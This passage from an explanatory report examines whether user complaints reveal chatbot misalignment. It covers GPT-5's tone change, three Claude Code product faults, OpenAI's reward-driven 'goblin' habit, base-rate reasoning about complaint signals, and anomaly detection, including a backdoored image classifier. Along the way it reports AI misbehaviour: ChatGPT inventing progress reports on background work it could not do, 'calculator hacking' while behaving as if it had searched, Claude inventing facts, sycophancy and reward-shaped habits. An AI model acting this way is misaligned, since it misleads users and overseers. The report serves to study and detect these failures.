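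Refusals need checking against the developer's rules. In another of Sheahan's cases, a user asked ChatGPT to rewrite a message requesting a gift card from someone, in an intimate context that resembled a romance scam. ChatGPT had earlier warned against asking for money, but it wrote the message anyway. If it had refused, the user might well have complained, even though OpenAI's usage policies would have supported the refusal.

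### GPT-5's cooler tone

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's main model on 7 August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it 'warmer and less annoying'* (2025) reports that they found its answers shorter and less engaging, and that some suspected OpenAI of cutting costs.

The cooler tone was at least partly intended. Dataconomy's *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (2025) quotes OpenAI describing GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, with fewer unnecessary emojis. OpenAI had reason to want this because it had withdrawn an overly flattering update to GPT-4o a few months earlier. It announced the change, but only users who read the announcement were told about it.

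OpenAI also meant to remove GPT-4o, but it failed to warn people. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that the older models disappeared from ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived, and found that losing GPT-4o was users' biggest complaint.

Some of the poor answers were unintended. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) described a system that "knows when to respond quickly and when to think longer". The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that the part that made this choice had been broken for much of launch day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025).

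A single complaint about GPT-5 could therefore combine a deliberate change in style, a deliberate but badly communicated withdrawal, and a fault. A reviewer has to separate them, because only the fault was a failure under OpenAI's own standard for the model.

OpenAI responded to all three. Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering, and let Plus subscribers go back to GPT-4o. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that he later extended this to all paying users and promised plenty of notice before removing the model again. In mid-August, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too formal. The change added small touches such as "Good question", and BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that its internal tests found no rise in sycophancy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and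 friendlier' with a big personality update* reports that users then complained about the warmer version too.

By January 2026, users could adjust ChatGPT's warmth and use of emojis. OpenAI announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

OpenAI's decision to change the tone doesn't prove that the original was a defect, since companies often change things simply to suit customers' preferences. But the users had noticed a real difference. Sheahan's AI judges compared conversations with the two models and found GPT-5's tone less colloquial than GPT-4o's. They also found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements, an improvement that few people would have written in to report.

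Giving users the warmth they ask for can also make a model less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) trained several models to be warmer and tested them on questions to which the user had added a wrong guess, such as "I think the answer is London" for the capital of France. The warmer models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. OpenAI described its change to GPT-5 as subtle, so GPT-5 may not have lost accuracy in the same way, but a reviewer should not assume that the version with fewer complaints is better.

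### Wrong answers that match expectations

People can also accept a wrong answer because they expected it. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on self-diagnosis with AI, summarises an experiment in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis from a written case and then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. They trusted the recommendation more, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their own diagnosis. This can be reasonable, because two independent opinions that agree are more likely to be right than either one alone.

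*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence of a bias. The researchers showed people long answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4, told them the model was usually but not always right, and let them check the answers online. After checking, people were more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. In a separate experiment, some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but it gave them no advantage overall.

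*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used questions chosen because fewer than half of people in a pilot study had answered them correctly. When a model's answer came without sources or an explanation, participants agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers but 67.2% of the right ones. They were also more confident about the wrong answers and spent less time on them.

This shows what can happen when the wrong answer is the one most people would have guessed. The researchers attribute it to their choice of questions, so it doesn't mean that people generally prefer wrong answers. Participants disagreed with about 33% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones. If they had reported every answer they disagreed with, a right answer would have been more likely to be reported than a wrong one.

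## Tracing a surprising behaviour to a product change or to training

A reviewer who has confirmed that a model behaved wrongly still doesn't know why. Misalignment has to come from what the model learned in training, but other things also affect what a user sees. The company adds its own instructions to each conversation (the system prompt), chooses settings such as how long the model reasons before answering, and runs software that controls how much of the earlier conversation the model receives. A change to any of these can suddenly make the same model behave differently.

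In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of an investigation prompted by complaints. Anthropic traced complaints about its coding agent to three product changes, while OpenAI traced its models' tendency to mention goblins to a reward used in training.

### The order of checks

Suppose users complain that an office assistant has started emailing clients without asking, and the reviewer has already ruled out doctored or prompted reports. The checks below are ordered roughly from least effort to most.

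1. Reproduce the behaviour. Run the same request many times in the same version of the app, with the user's settings and conversation history.
2. Compare model versions. If the previous model asks first and the new one doesn't, the cause is the new model or something the company released alongside it.
3. Hold the prompt fixed. Companies often rewrite the system prompt for a new model, so send both models exactly the same text.
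4. Remove the product's own instructions, first all of them and then one line at a time. If the assistant asks again once the line "avoid unnecessary questions" is gone, that line contributed.
5. Segment the complaints by user setting, such as personality, reasoning effort or automatic approval, and compare each group's share of the complaints with its share of all use.
6. Examine the training data and the rewards, which are the scores that training uses to make some outputs more likely than others.

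Outsiders can do much of the first four through a developer's API, which lets programmers send text to a model without using the developer's app. The last two usually need records that only the developer has.

The first check can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects 2% of conversations, a tester who tries 50 will miss it 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Testing one change at a time can also miss faults that occur only when two changes are combined.

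OpenAI worked through most of these checks in October 2025, after complaints that its coding agent Codex had got worse around the launch of a new model. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the company moved all its staff to the setup that customers used and removed more than 60 internal switches that could make one user's version differ from another's. The company then tested successive versions of the program, two months of prompt changes, and each type of hardware.

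The team found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and Codex lost accuracy each time it summarised a long conversation to save space. A bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. At that rate, a tester would need about 1,200 random sessions for a 95% chance of including an affected one.

The model itself caused some of the trouble. When an edit failed, it sometimes deleted the whole file and created it again, which could go wrong if something interrupted it halfway. OpenAI planned to fix this by improving later models.

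The investigation also missed a fault. Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, dates it to a change that first reached users on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. After that change, programs that Codex started no longer received the same environment settings as programs the user started. According to Fitch, this happened only in the public release, and only on computers set up in certain ways. OpenAI fixed the fault in January 2026, after Fitch found the cause and reported it.

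### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which reads and edits files and runs programs on a user's computer. From early March 2026, users complained that it had become careless and forgetful. On 23 April, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which attributed the problems to three changes.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
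|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limit on the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Claude Code sends a reasoning effort level with each request. A higher level generally gives better answers, but they take longer and use up more of the user's allowance. At the "high" level, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the app seemed frozen, so Anthropic made "medium" the default. In Anthropic's own tests, medium had been only slightly less capable and much faster. Anthropic announced the change in the app and made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium, and some complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent.

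**The caching bug.** A language model rereads the conversation at every turn, including its own earlier reasoning. To save work, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, but discard it after a period of inactivity. If the user then resumes a long conversation, the servers must process it again, which takes a lot of computation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. A user who returned to a conversation of 900,000 tokens (words and word fragments) could use up a significant part of their allowance with one message.

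Anthropic meant to reduce this cost by deleting old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, leaving only the latest block. Suppose a programmer comes back from lunch, and Claude reasons that it must not rename a function because another program depends on it. Two turns later that reasoning is gone, and Claude renames the function. The repeated deletions also stopped the conversation from matching the cached copy, which Anthropic thinks is why some users' allowances ran out unusually fast.

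Opus 4.7 tended to write long replies, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions, and to 100 words in a final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop from the length limit for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line.

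A drop of that size is hard to detect. If Claude normally completes 80% of the tasks in a test, the results of two separate batches of 500 tasks on an unchanged product would differ by three percentage points or more about a quarter of the time. Running the same tasks with and without the line reduces this noise, but the tests still have to include the kind of work that the line affects.

### Why Anthropic couldn't reproduce the complaints

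Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither internal use nor tests reproduced the problems. Many employees were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Two unrelated experiments made the caching bug especially hard to find. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the app displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most sessions. The bug also required a session left idle for an hour, which a quick test is unlikely to include. It had already passed several human and automated code reviews, and finding the cause took more than a week.

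Anthropic also struggled at first to tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Suppose 2% of sessions normally lead to a complaint, and a bug doubles that rate in the 5% of sessions that have been idle. The overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.1%, which is easy to miss. But if the developer compares idle sessions with the rest, it sees 4% against 2%.

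### Was training to blame?

These three product changes, rather than training, caused the surprising behaviour. Programmers who used the same models through the API, without Claude Code's settings, were unaffected, and Anthropic fixed all three problems without retraining a model. Users had good reason to be surprised, but a reviewer would have been wrong to count their reports as evidence of misalignment.

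The three changes may not explain every complaint. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had set effort to the maximum and still found Claude Code "extremely sloppy". The lower default effort can't explain his experience, though the caching bug might.

Cherny ran into the same difficulty. He posted on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, and first pointed to the lower default and to "adaptive thinking", a feature introduced on 9 February that lets the model decide how long to reason. Some hours later, he reported reading five transcripts from a dissatisfied user. Every request had used high effort, so the lower default wasn't the cause. Claude had invented details, such as the version number of a payment service, on turns where it had done no reasoning. He suspected that adaptive thinking was giving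 some turns too little reasoning, and suggested switching it off. One user replied that this made a huge difference, but another still got poor results.

Adaptive thinking isn't among the three causes in Anthropic's final account. If Cherny's suspicion was right, part of the problem was more closely related to training than the rest, because the model was misjudging how much reasoning a question needed. A product setting and training can also combine to produce a behaviour. A lack of reasoning may explain why Claude got a version number wrong, but it doesn't fully explain why Claude invented one when it could have checked or admitted that it didn't know.

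According to the dates in the table, none of the three changes was active between 10 and 16 April, at least for users who had installed the update. A complaint about a session on 13 April therefore needs another explanation. So does one from May, although InfoQ reports that a Reddit user still found the length instructions in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

### The goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company then looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company wasn't particularly alarmed, and it gives no absolute figures, so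 both words may still have been rare.

With GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a bigger rise. This time OpenAI segmented the mentions by personality, a setting that lets users choose ChatGPT's style. The "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". To compare its rate with everyone else's, we divide each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses:

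- Nerdy: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 26.7
- all other responses: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 ≈ 0.342
- ratio: 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78

On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other response.

This ratio doesn't show that training was responsible. The Nerdy system prompt included instructions to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness. OpenAI thinks these instructions explain part of the habit. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

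OpenAI therefore examined the rewards used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to a task, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI used Codex to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

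OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets there were or how much higher the scores were. If there were 21, for example, and the reward favoured creatures in 16, a reward with no preference would favour them in 16 or more by chance only about 1.3% of the time. Answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have been responding to the playfulness. The effect on training would be much the same, because training reinforces the words along with the style.

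*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* uses a more direct test, in which researchers remove the suspect part of a reward and train the model again. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two AI judges with different hidden preferences score every answer. The researchers split one judge's score into the part it shares with the other judge, c (the average of the two scores), and the part due to its own preference, s (half the difference). They then train a model on

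r = c + αs.

If the judges give an answer 8 and 6, then c = 7 and s = 1. With α = 1, the reward is the first judge's score of 8. With α = 0, it is 7 and the preference is gone.

In both cases tested, setting α to 0 stopped the model from picking up the judge's preference, although it still learned the format of the task. The preference accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in the reward, so a bias that looks negligible in the scores can still change a model. This is a good reason to audit rewards even when they seem to work. A badly chosen reward had already made GPT-4o too flattering in an earlier OpenAI update.

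### How the goblins spread

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt. But as mentions of goblins became more common under that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if they tripled from 3% to 9% of answers with the prompt, they might also have tripled from 0.04% to 0.12% of answers without it.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could make this worse. Training rewards playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers as examples for it to imitate, a method called supervised fine-tuning, and the model learns the habit again from its own writing. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs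 were legitimate.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested when a habit like this spreads. They fine-tuned two small open models on four habits, one of which was saying "Goblin", each under 15 different system prompts. This gave them 2 × 4 × 15 = 120 models. For each one they calculated

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

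Narrowness is high when a habit stays where the model learned it and zero when the habit appears equally everywhere. The researchers also measured how differently each model represented the training prompt and its default prompt before fine-tuning. Habits tended to be narrower when this difference was larger, with correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. The researchers attribute this to a default persona that influences all the others, so that training that changes it spreads widely, while training under a very different persona stays more local.

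A model that learned to say "Goblin" under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" said it 56% of the time under that prompt and 39% of the time under others, a gap of 17 percentage points. When a model learned the habit under a "playful mentor" prompt, the gap was 62 points, so the habit spread much less to other prompts.

OpenAI's Nerdy prompt also described a playful mentor, so these results suggest that training under it shouldn't have spread the goblin habit far. But Zhao and colleagues taught the word by giving small models examples to copy, whereas OpenAI used a reward on a much larger model. Zhao and colleagues also found that when they first trained a model to say "Goblin" under the default prompt, the habit spread much more widely in later training, with narrowness falling from 63.5 to 4.8 points. That fits OpenAI's feedback loop, if the reused answers taught the model to mention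 goblins in ordinary conversations. OpenAI has not published an experiment measuring how much the loop contributed.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. Retiring the personality had an immediate effect because it had been producing two-thirds of the goblin mentions. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had a Nerdy personality, so the behaviour no longer depended on the prompt.

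OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that began "Never talk about goblins". Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reported that the instruction appeared in the program's published files. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* suggests that attention to the instruction prompted OpenAI to explain itself.

The instruction hides the habit without removing it from the model. Someone who compared GPT-5.5 with its predecessor only inside Codex might wrongly conclude that training had removed it. OpenAI has published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so any user can compare the model's behaviour with and without it.

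As a fix, Zhao and colleagues propose a training penalty that discourages the model from changing how it answers under the default prompt while it learns a new behaviour under another prompt. In the "helpful assistant" case, this cut the rate of "Goblin" under other prompts from 39% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 61%. A developer can apply the penalty without knowing which odd behaviour to look for, which would have helped OpenAI.

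### Does a harmless habit count as misalignment?

One could reasonably argue that the model's habit of mentioning goblins doesn't count as misalignment. A goblin in a metaphor harms nobody, and OpenAI says a single one could be charming. The model wasn't pursuing a goal. Every model also has many habits that nobody chose, such as favourite adjectives, and they all come from training. If each of them counts, every model is misaligned in nearly every conversation, and the term no longer helps a reviewer decide which reports to read first.

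Others use "misalignment" more broadly. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts sloppy work and overselling as misalignment. *the goblins are the paperclips* argues that the goblins in particular matter. Its title refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into them. The essay argues that in both cases a system finds an unintended way to satisfy a narrow goal, and the behaviour then spreads to situations where nobody wanted it. This requires neither great intelligence nor a plan. The essay adds that people noticed the goblins only because anyone can search for a noun, and that a model that became slightly overconfident would be much harder to catch.

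The essay is right that the process matters more than the word. Its claim that most such leaks go unnoticed is plausible, but it gives no count. A process that can produce dangerous behaviour can also produce behaviour that isn't misaligned.

Here, a behaviour counts as misaligned if training caused it and it departs from a stated standard. OpenAI has good evidence that training was the cause, but whether there was a departure depends on the conversation. Someone who chose the Nerdy personality had asked for playful language, so a mention of a goblin fit the request. A lawyer who asks for a plain summary of a lease and reads about "the gremlin in clause four" hasn't received what she asked for, so this is a very mild case of misalignment.

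The test for misalignment shouldn't require harm, because a developer would then have to wait for damage before calling anything misaligned. It is better to record severity separately. The goblins would score close to zero for severity, but they still deserved an investigation because the same reward process shapes behaviour that matters more.

### What users noticed and what they couldn't know

In both cases, users were right that something had changed, but they were much less reliable at identifying the cause, even when they had a lot of data.

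One example is the best-known complaint about Claude Code, which Nolan attributes to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) posted a report with the same figures, written by Claude from the logs of 6,852 sessions. Claude read 6.6 files per edit in early February and 2.0 in mid-March. The share of the user's messages with signs of frustration rose from 5.8% to 9.8%.

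The report blamed a cut in Claude's reasoning and linked the decline to an update that hid the reasoning from users. Cherny replied that this update changed only the display. The report's weekly figures also raise doubts. Claude read 6.3 files per edit in the week of 2 February and 2.8 in the week of 16 February, so most of the decline came before Anthropic made the first of its three changes on 4 March.

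The introduction of Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking in February fits these dates better, but a change in the user's projects might too. The ratio had been 21.8 a week earlier still, so it evidently varied a lot with the work. In early March, the user also began running five to ten or more sessions at once, up from one to three. A fairer test would give both versions of Claude Code the same tasks.

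Another of the report's figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The user's small program for catching phrases such as "should I continue?" caught 173 in the 17 days after 8 March and none before. But the user wrote the program in response to this behaviour and added each phrase after an incident, so it was bound to find more of them afterwards.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was secretly making Claude worse because it was short of computing power. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company denied degrading its models on purpose but admitted that demand had stretched its systems. All three changes would tend to save computing power, so the suspicion wasn't absurd. Transcripts couldn't settle the question, though, because a model with a lower effort level behaves the same whatever the company's motive.

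Some users told Nolan or wrote online that they felt "gaslit" because Anthropic had at first implied that users were largely to blame. The company had grounds for part of its early response, since it had announced the new default and users could change it. But it treated one plausible explanation as if it applied to everyone, and some users did the same with their own explanations.

Complaints were most useful when a developer could connect them to a log. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback from inside Claude Code or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that ran the conversation.

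Developers can also count complaints automatically. According to Scientific American, Claude Code searches for fixed word patterns that suggest frustration, so that Anthropic can see whether their rate rises or falls between releases. Such a count can show which release to examine first. It would have missed the goblins, because users who are mildly charmed by them don't express frustration. Users who found ChatGPT overfamiliar hadn't complained about goblins either, and OpenAI counted the word only because one of its own researchers had asked.

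## Calculating how much a report of surprise tells

A developer can use a jump in complaints to decide which release to examine. A reviewer judging a single complaint needs to know how likely the conversation is to contain misalignment. That probability depends on how common misalignment is across all conversations, and on how much more often users complain when it is present than when it is absent.

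### Bayes' rule

A flag is anything a reviewer uses to pick out conversations, such as a complaint or an expression of surprise. Its sensitivity is the share of misaligned conversations that it picks out, and its false alarm rate is the share of other conversations that it picks out. Reviewers mostly care about its predictive value, the share of flagged conversations that contain misalignment, which depends on the sensitivity, the false alarm rate and the base rate of misalignment.

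Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The rule is

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (sensitivity ÷ false alarm rate).

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives a medical example. A test comes back positive for 99% of people who have a disease and 1% of people who don't, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 99. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a positive result raises the odds of having it from 1:9,999 to 99:9,999, or about 1:101. Someone who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, which is called the base-rate fallacy.

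The two competing views of surprise reports imply different likelihood ratios. If surprise tracks misalignment, the ratio is well above 1. If surprise only reflects miscalibrated expectations, correct behaviour surprises users as often as misaligned behaviour does, so the ratio is 1 and a report doesn't change the odds of misalignment. The ratio can also be below 1. In the experiment with deliberately tricky questions, participants disagreed with about 22% of wrong answers and 33% of right ones, a ratio of about two-thirds.

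### OpenAI's study of worsening sentiment

Sheahan's work at OpenAI comes closest to measuring such a ratio for a deployed chatbot. AI judges searched past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood got worse, assessed whether ChatGPT had done anything misaligned that might explain the decline, and quoted the evidence. AI models then grouped the cases by theme. Conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec.

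The judges also scored the severity of each problem from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (the most severe). Sheahan tested them on a mixture of real conversations and ones in which people had tried to provoke bad behaviour, using human experts' scores as the correct answers. GPT-5's scores were closest to the experts', followed by those of the older model o3 and then o1. Giving a judge more time to think also helped, but less than using a newer model.

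The models ranked in the same order by F1 score, the harmonic mean of predictive value and sensitivity. The better judges scored higher mainly because they found more of the real problems.

The test set, like the 52 posts used to check the scoring of reports from X, contained a larger share of problems than ordinary traffic does, so the judges' F1 scores would be lower in use. For example, a judge might catch 80% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of other conversations. If half the test conversations contain a violation, 94% of its flags are correct and its F1 score is 0.86. If only 1% contain a violation, 14% of the same judge's flags are correct and its F1 score is 0.24.

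There are also reasons to be careful with the factor of two. A judge that can see the user getting angry may look harder for something ChatGPT did wrong. Length could also matter, since a user's mood takes several messages to deteriorate and a long conversation gives ChatGPT more chances to break a rule. Comparing conversations of equal length, and hiding the user's reactions from whichever judge looks for violations, would deal with both problems. The post doesn't describe such a comparison.

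### What a factor of two is worth

OpenAI has not published the share of conversations with worsening sentiment or the share with violations, so the inputs here are assumptions. Suppose violations occur in 1% of conversations and sentiment worsens in 5%. Out of 100,000 conversations, we would get:

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment worsened | 95 | 4,905 | 5,000 |
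| Sentiment did not worsen | 905 | 94,095 | 95,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

About 1.9% of the flagged conversations contain a violation, twice the rate in unflagged conversations. The flag catches about 9.5% of all violations. It also flags 4,905 of the 99,000 conversations without a violation, a false alarm rate of just under 5%, so its likelihood ratio is about 1.92.

The share of violations caught doesn't depend on the base rate. Let f be the share of conversations flagged, and q the rate of violations in the others. The flagged conversations contribute 2q × f violations and the rest contribute q × (1 − f), so the share caught is

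2qf ÷ (2qf + q(1 − f)) = 2f ÷ (1 + f).

A more sensitive search for unhappy users would raise f. If the factor stayed at two and the base rate at 1%, the results would be:

| Conversations flagged | Flagged conversations with a violation | Share of all violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.90% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 1.67% | 33% |
| 50% | 1.33% | 67% |

The developer would have to review half of all conversations to catch two-thirds of the violations. In practice the factor would probably also fall, because a wider search would include milder and more doubtful cases of unhappiness.

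The predictive value rises with the base rate. With 5% of conversations flagged, the predictive value would be 0.19% if violations occurred in one conversation in 1,000, and 19% if they occurred in one in ten. A stronger signal would also raise it. At a base rate of 1%, if flagged conversations were ten times as likely as unflagged ones to contain a violation, 6.9% of them would contain one, and the flag would catch 34% of all conversations with violations.

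OpenAI has since published some real base rates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to grade ChatGPT replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It found fabricated facts in 268 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies. For GPT-5.4, the rates per 100,000 included 110 for disallowed sexual content, 35 for "calculator hacking" and 4 for self-harm content. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for something.

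These rates are per reply, and a conversation can contain many replies. If each of ten replies had an independent 0.268% chance of containing a fabricated fact, about 2.6% of conversations would have at least one, so an overall base rate of 1% is plausible. But a reviewer looking for one particular fault would find it much less often. Even if worsening sentiment doubled the chance of calculator hacking, the reviewer would have to read about 1,500 flagged replies to find a case.

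### Worsening sentiment is not surprise

In another of Sheahan's cases, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to keep working in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress reports. The user grew more frustrated over several hours of waiting. Only one of the seven published cases, the macro that deleted a user's data, mentions surprise. The cases are illustrations rather than a random sample, but they give no reason to treat the factor of two as a measurement of surprise.

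No published study seems to have measured how often a chatbot had violated its specification when a user was surprised by it. The closest work is on robots. In *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025) assembled about 16 hours of recordings in which 42 people talked to a social robot or a voice assistant, both powered by language models. Two coders marked each point where the robot departed from its design, for instance by talking over the user. They separately marked each point where the user interrupted to correct a mismatch between the robot's behavior and the user's expectations.

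The coders found 414 errors (departures from the design) and 224 corrective interruptions. Cao and colleagues explain that the two only partly overlap, because users let some errors pass and objected to some behaviour that was working as designed. They don't give the size of the overlap, but if each interruption addressed at most one error, users corrected at most 54% of the errors (224 ÷ 414) and may have corrected far fewer.

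The gap also varied a lot. In discussions of a political question, the social robot made 85 errors and drew 82 interruptions, while the voice assistant made 88 errors and drew 27. The topics and participants differed, so the type of robot may not be the reason. But if a signal's frequency can change threefold while the number of errors hardly changes, the signal would need separate calibration for each product. Interruptions also aren't the same as surprise, since a surprised person may politely wait to speak.

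Robots have an advantage here because they can watch the user, while a text chatbot has only the user's next message, if there is one. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) built a system that detected errors from people's facial movements and speech faster than waiting for them to report a problem.

Finding the user's reaction in that message is harder than it sounds. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations by whether it contained feedback on the previous answer, then asked GPT-4o-mini to do the same. With their improved prompt, it found 36% of the messages with feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. By the paper's own counts, at least 61% of all the messages contained feedback, so random flags would have been right at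 least as often. GPT-4o-mini was a small model, and OpenAI's judges are surely better at this.

Liu and colleagues also found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the conversations they read, users tended to praise a model for going along with improper requests. Praise may therefore be the better warning sign for violations of that kind.

### Anomaly detection and false alarms

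An anomaly detector can search for odd behaviour without waiting for anyone to react. The developer chooses a reference set, such as last month's conversations. A program scores how unusual each new conversation is compared with that set, for example by its surprisal, and flags any conversation that scores above a threshold. If the developer sets the threshold so that one reference conversation in 1,000 exceeds it, the program will flag about 0.1% of ordinary conversations as long as traffic stays the same.

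A lower threshold catches more real problems but also raises more false alarms. Axelsson illustrates this with a detector that classifies anyone with a big red nose as a clown. It finds every clown, but it also flags Rudolph the reindeer.

Axelsson distinguished two strategies for programs that search computer logs for break-ins. Anomaly detection treats anything unusual as suspect, while policy detection looks for behaviour that someone has ruled out in advance. A surprised user is doing something like anomaly detection, by comparing the model's behaviour with what they expected. A judge that compares a conversation with the Model Spec is doing policy detection, and the base-rate problem affects both strategies.

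In Axelsson's example, cutting false alarms matters far more than catching the last few traces of an intrusion. A small office network produces a million log records a day, and two attempted break-ins leave traces in ten records each. Suppose a detector catches all 20 of those records and wrongly flags one ordinary record in 100,000. It will raise about ten false alarms, and two-thirds of its alarms will be real. If it catches only 70% of the 20, that share drops to 58%. But if it catches all 20 and wrongly flags one ordinary record in 1,000, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms, and 2% of its alarms will be real. Axelsson expects nobody to respond to alarms that are so rarely real.

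Large chatbots have many more events to search. ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to a figure that TechRound reported and OpenAI confirmed in 2025. The total is probably higher now, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) suggests. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, an output that appears once in a million replies would appear 2,500 times a day. A detector that caught every one of these but wrongly flagged one reply in 100,000 would also raise 25,000 false alarms a day, ten for each real case.

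For the same reason, a startling screenshot is weak evidence of how often a model misbehaves. A widely used model that behaves well 999,999 times in a million will still produce enough bad replies to fill a social media feed every day.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Some misbehaviour produces output that looks normal. A model may give the right answer for the wrong reason, like the simulated animals that found food by alternating between eating and not eating. Mechanistic anomaly detection tests whether a model produced an output through its usual internal process, even if researchers don't fully understand that process.

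*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses the example of a program that labels pictures. The program may call a picture an airplane because it has detected wings, or because someone secretly trained it to say "airplane" whenever it sees a small checkerboard. To tell these cases apart, the researchers start with trusted examples on which the program works normally. They make many small random changes to the program's weights, and after each change they record how strongly it still supports its original answer for the trusted examples and for the new picture.

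If two pictures depend on the same internal machinery, the same changes will help or harm both. Damaging the wing detector, for example, affects all the ordinary airplane pictures but not the one with the checkerboard. The method therefore calculates the correlation between results on the new picture and results on the trusted examples, and treats a low correlation as an anomaly.

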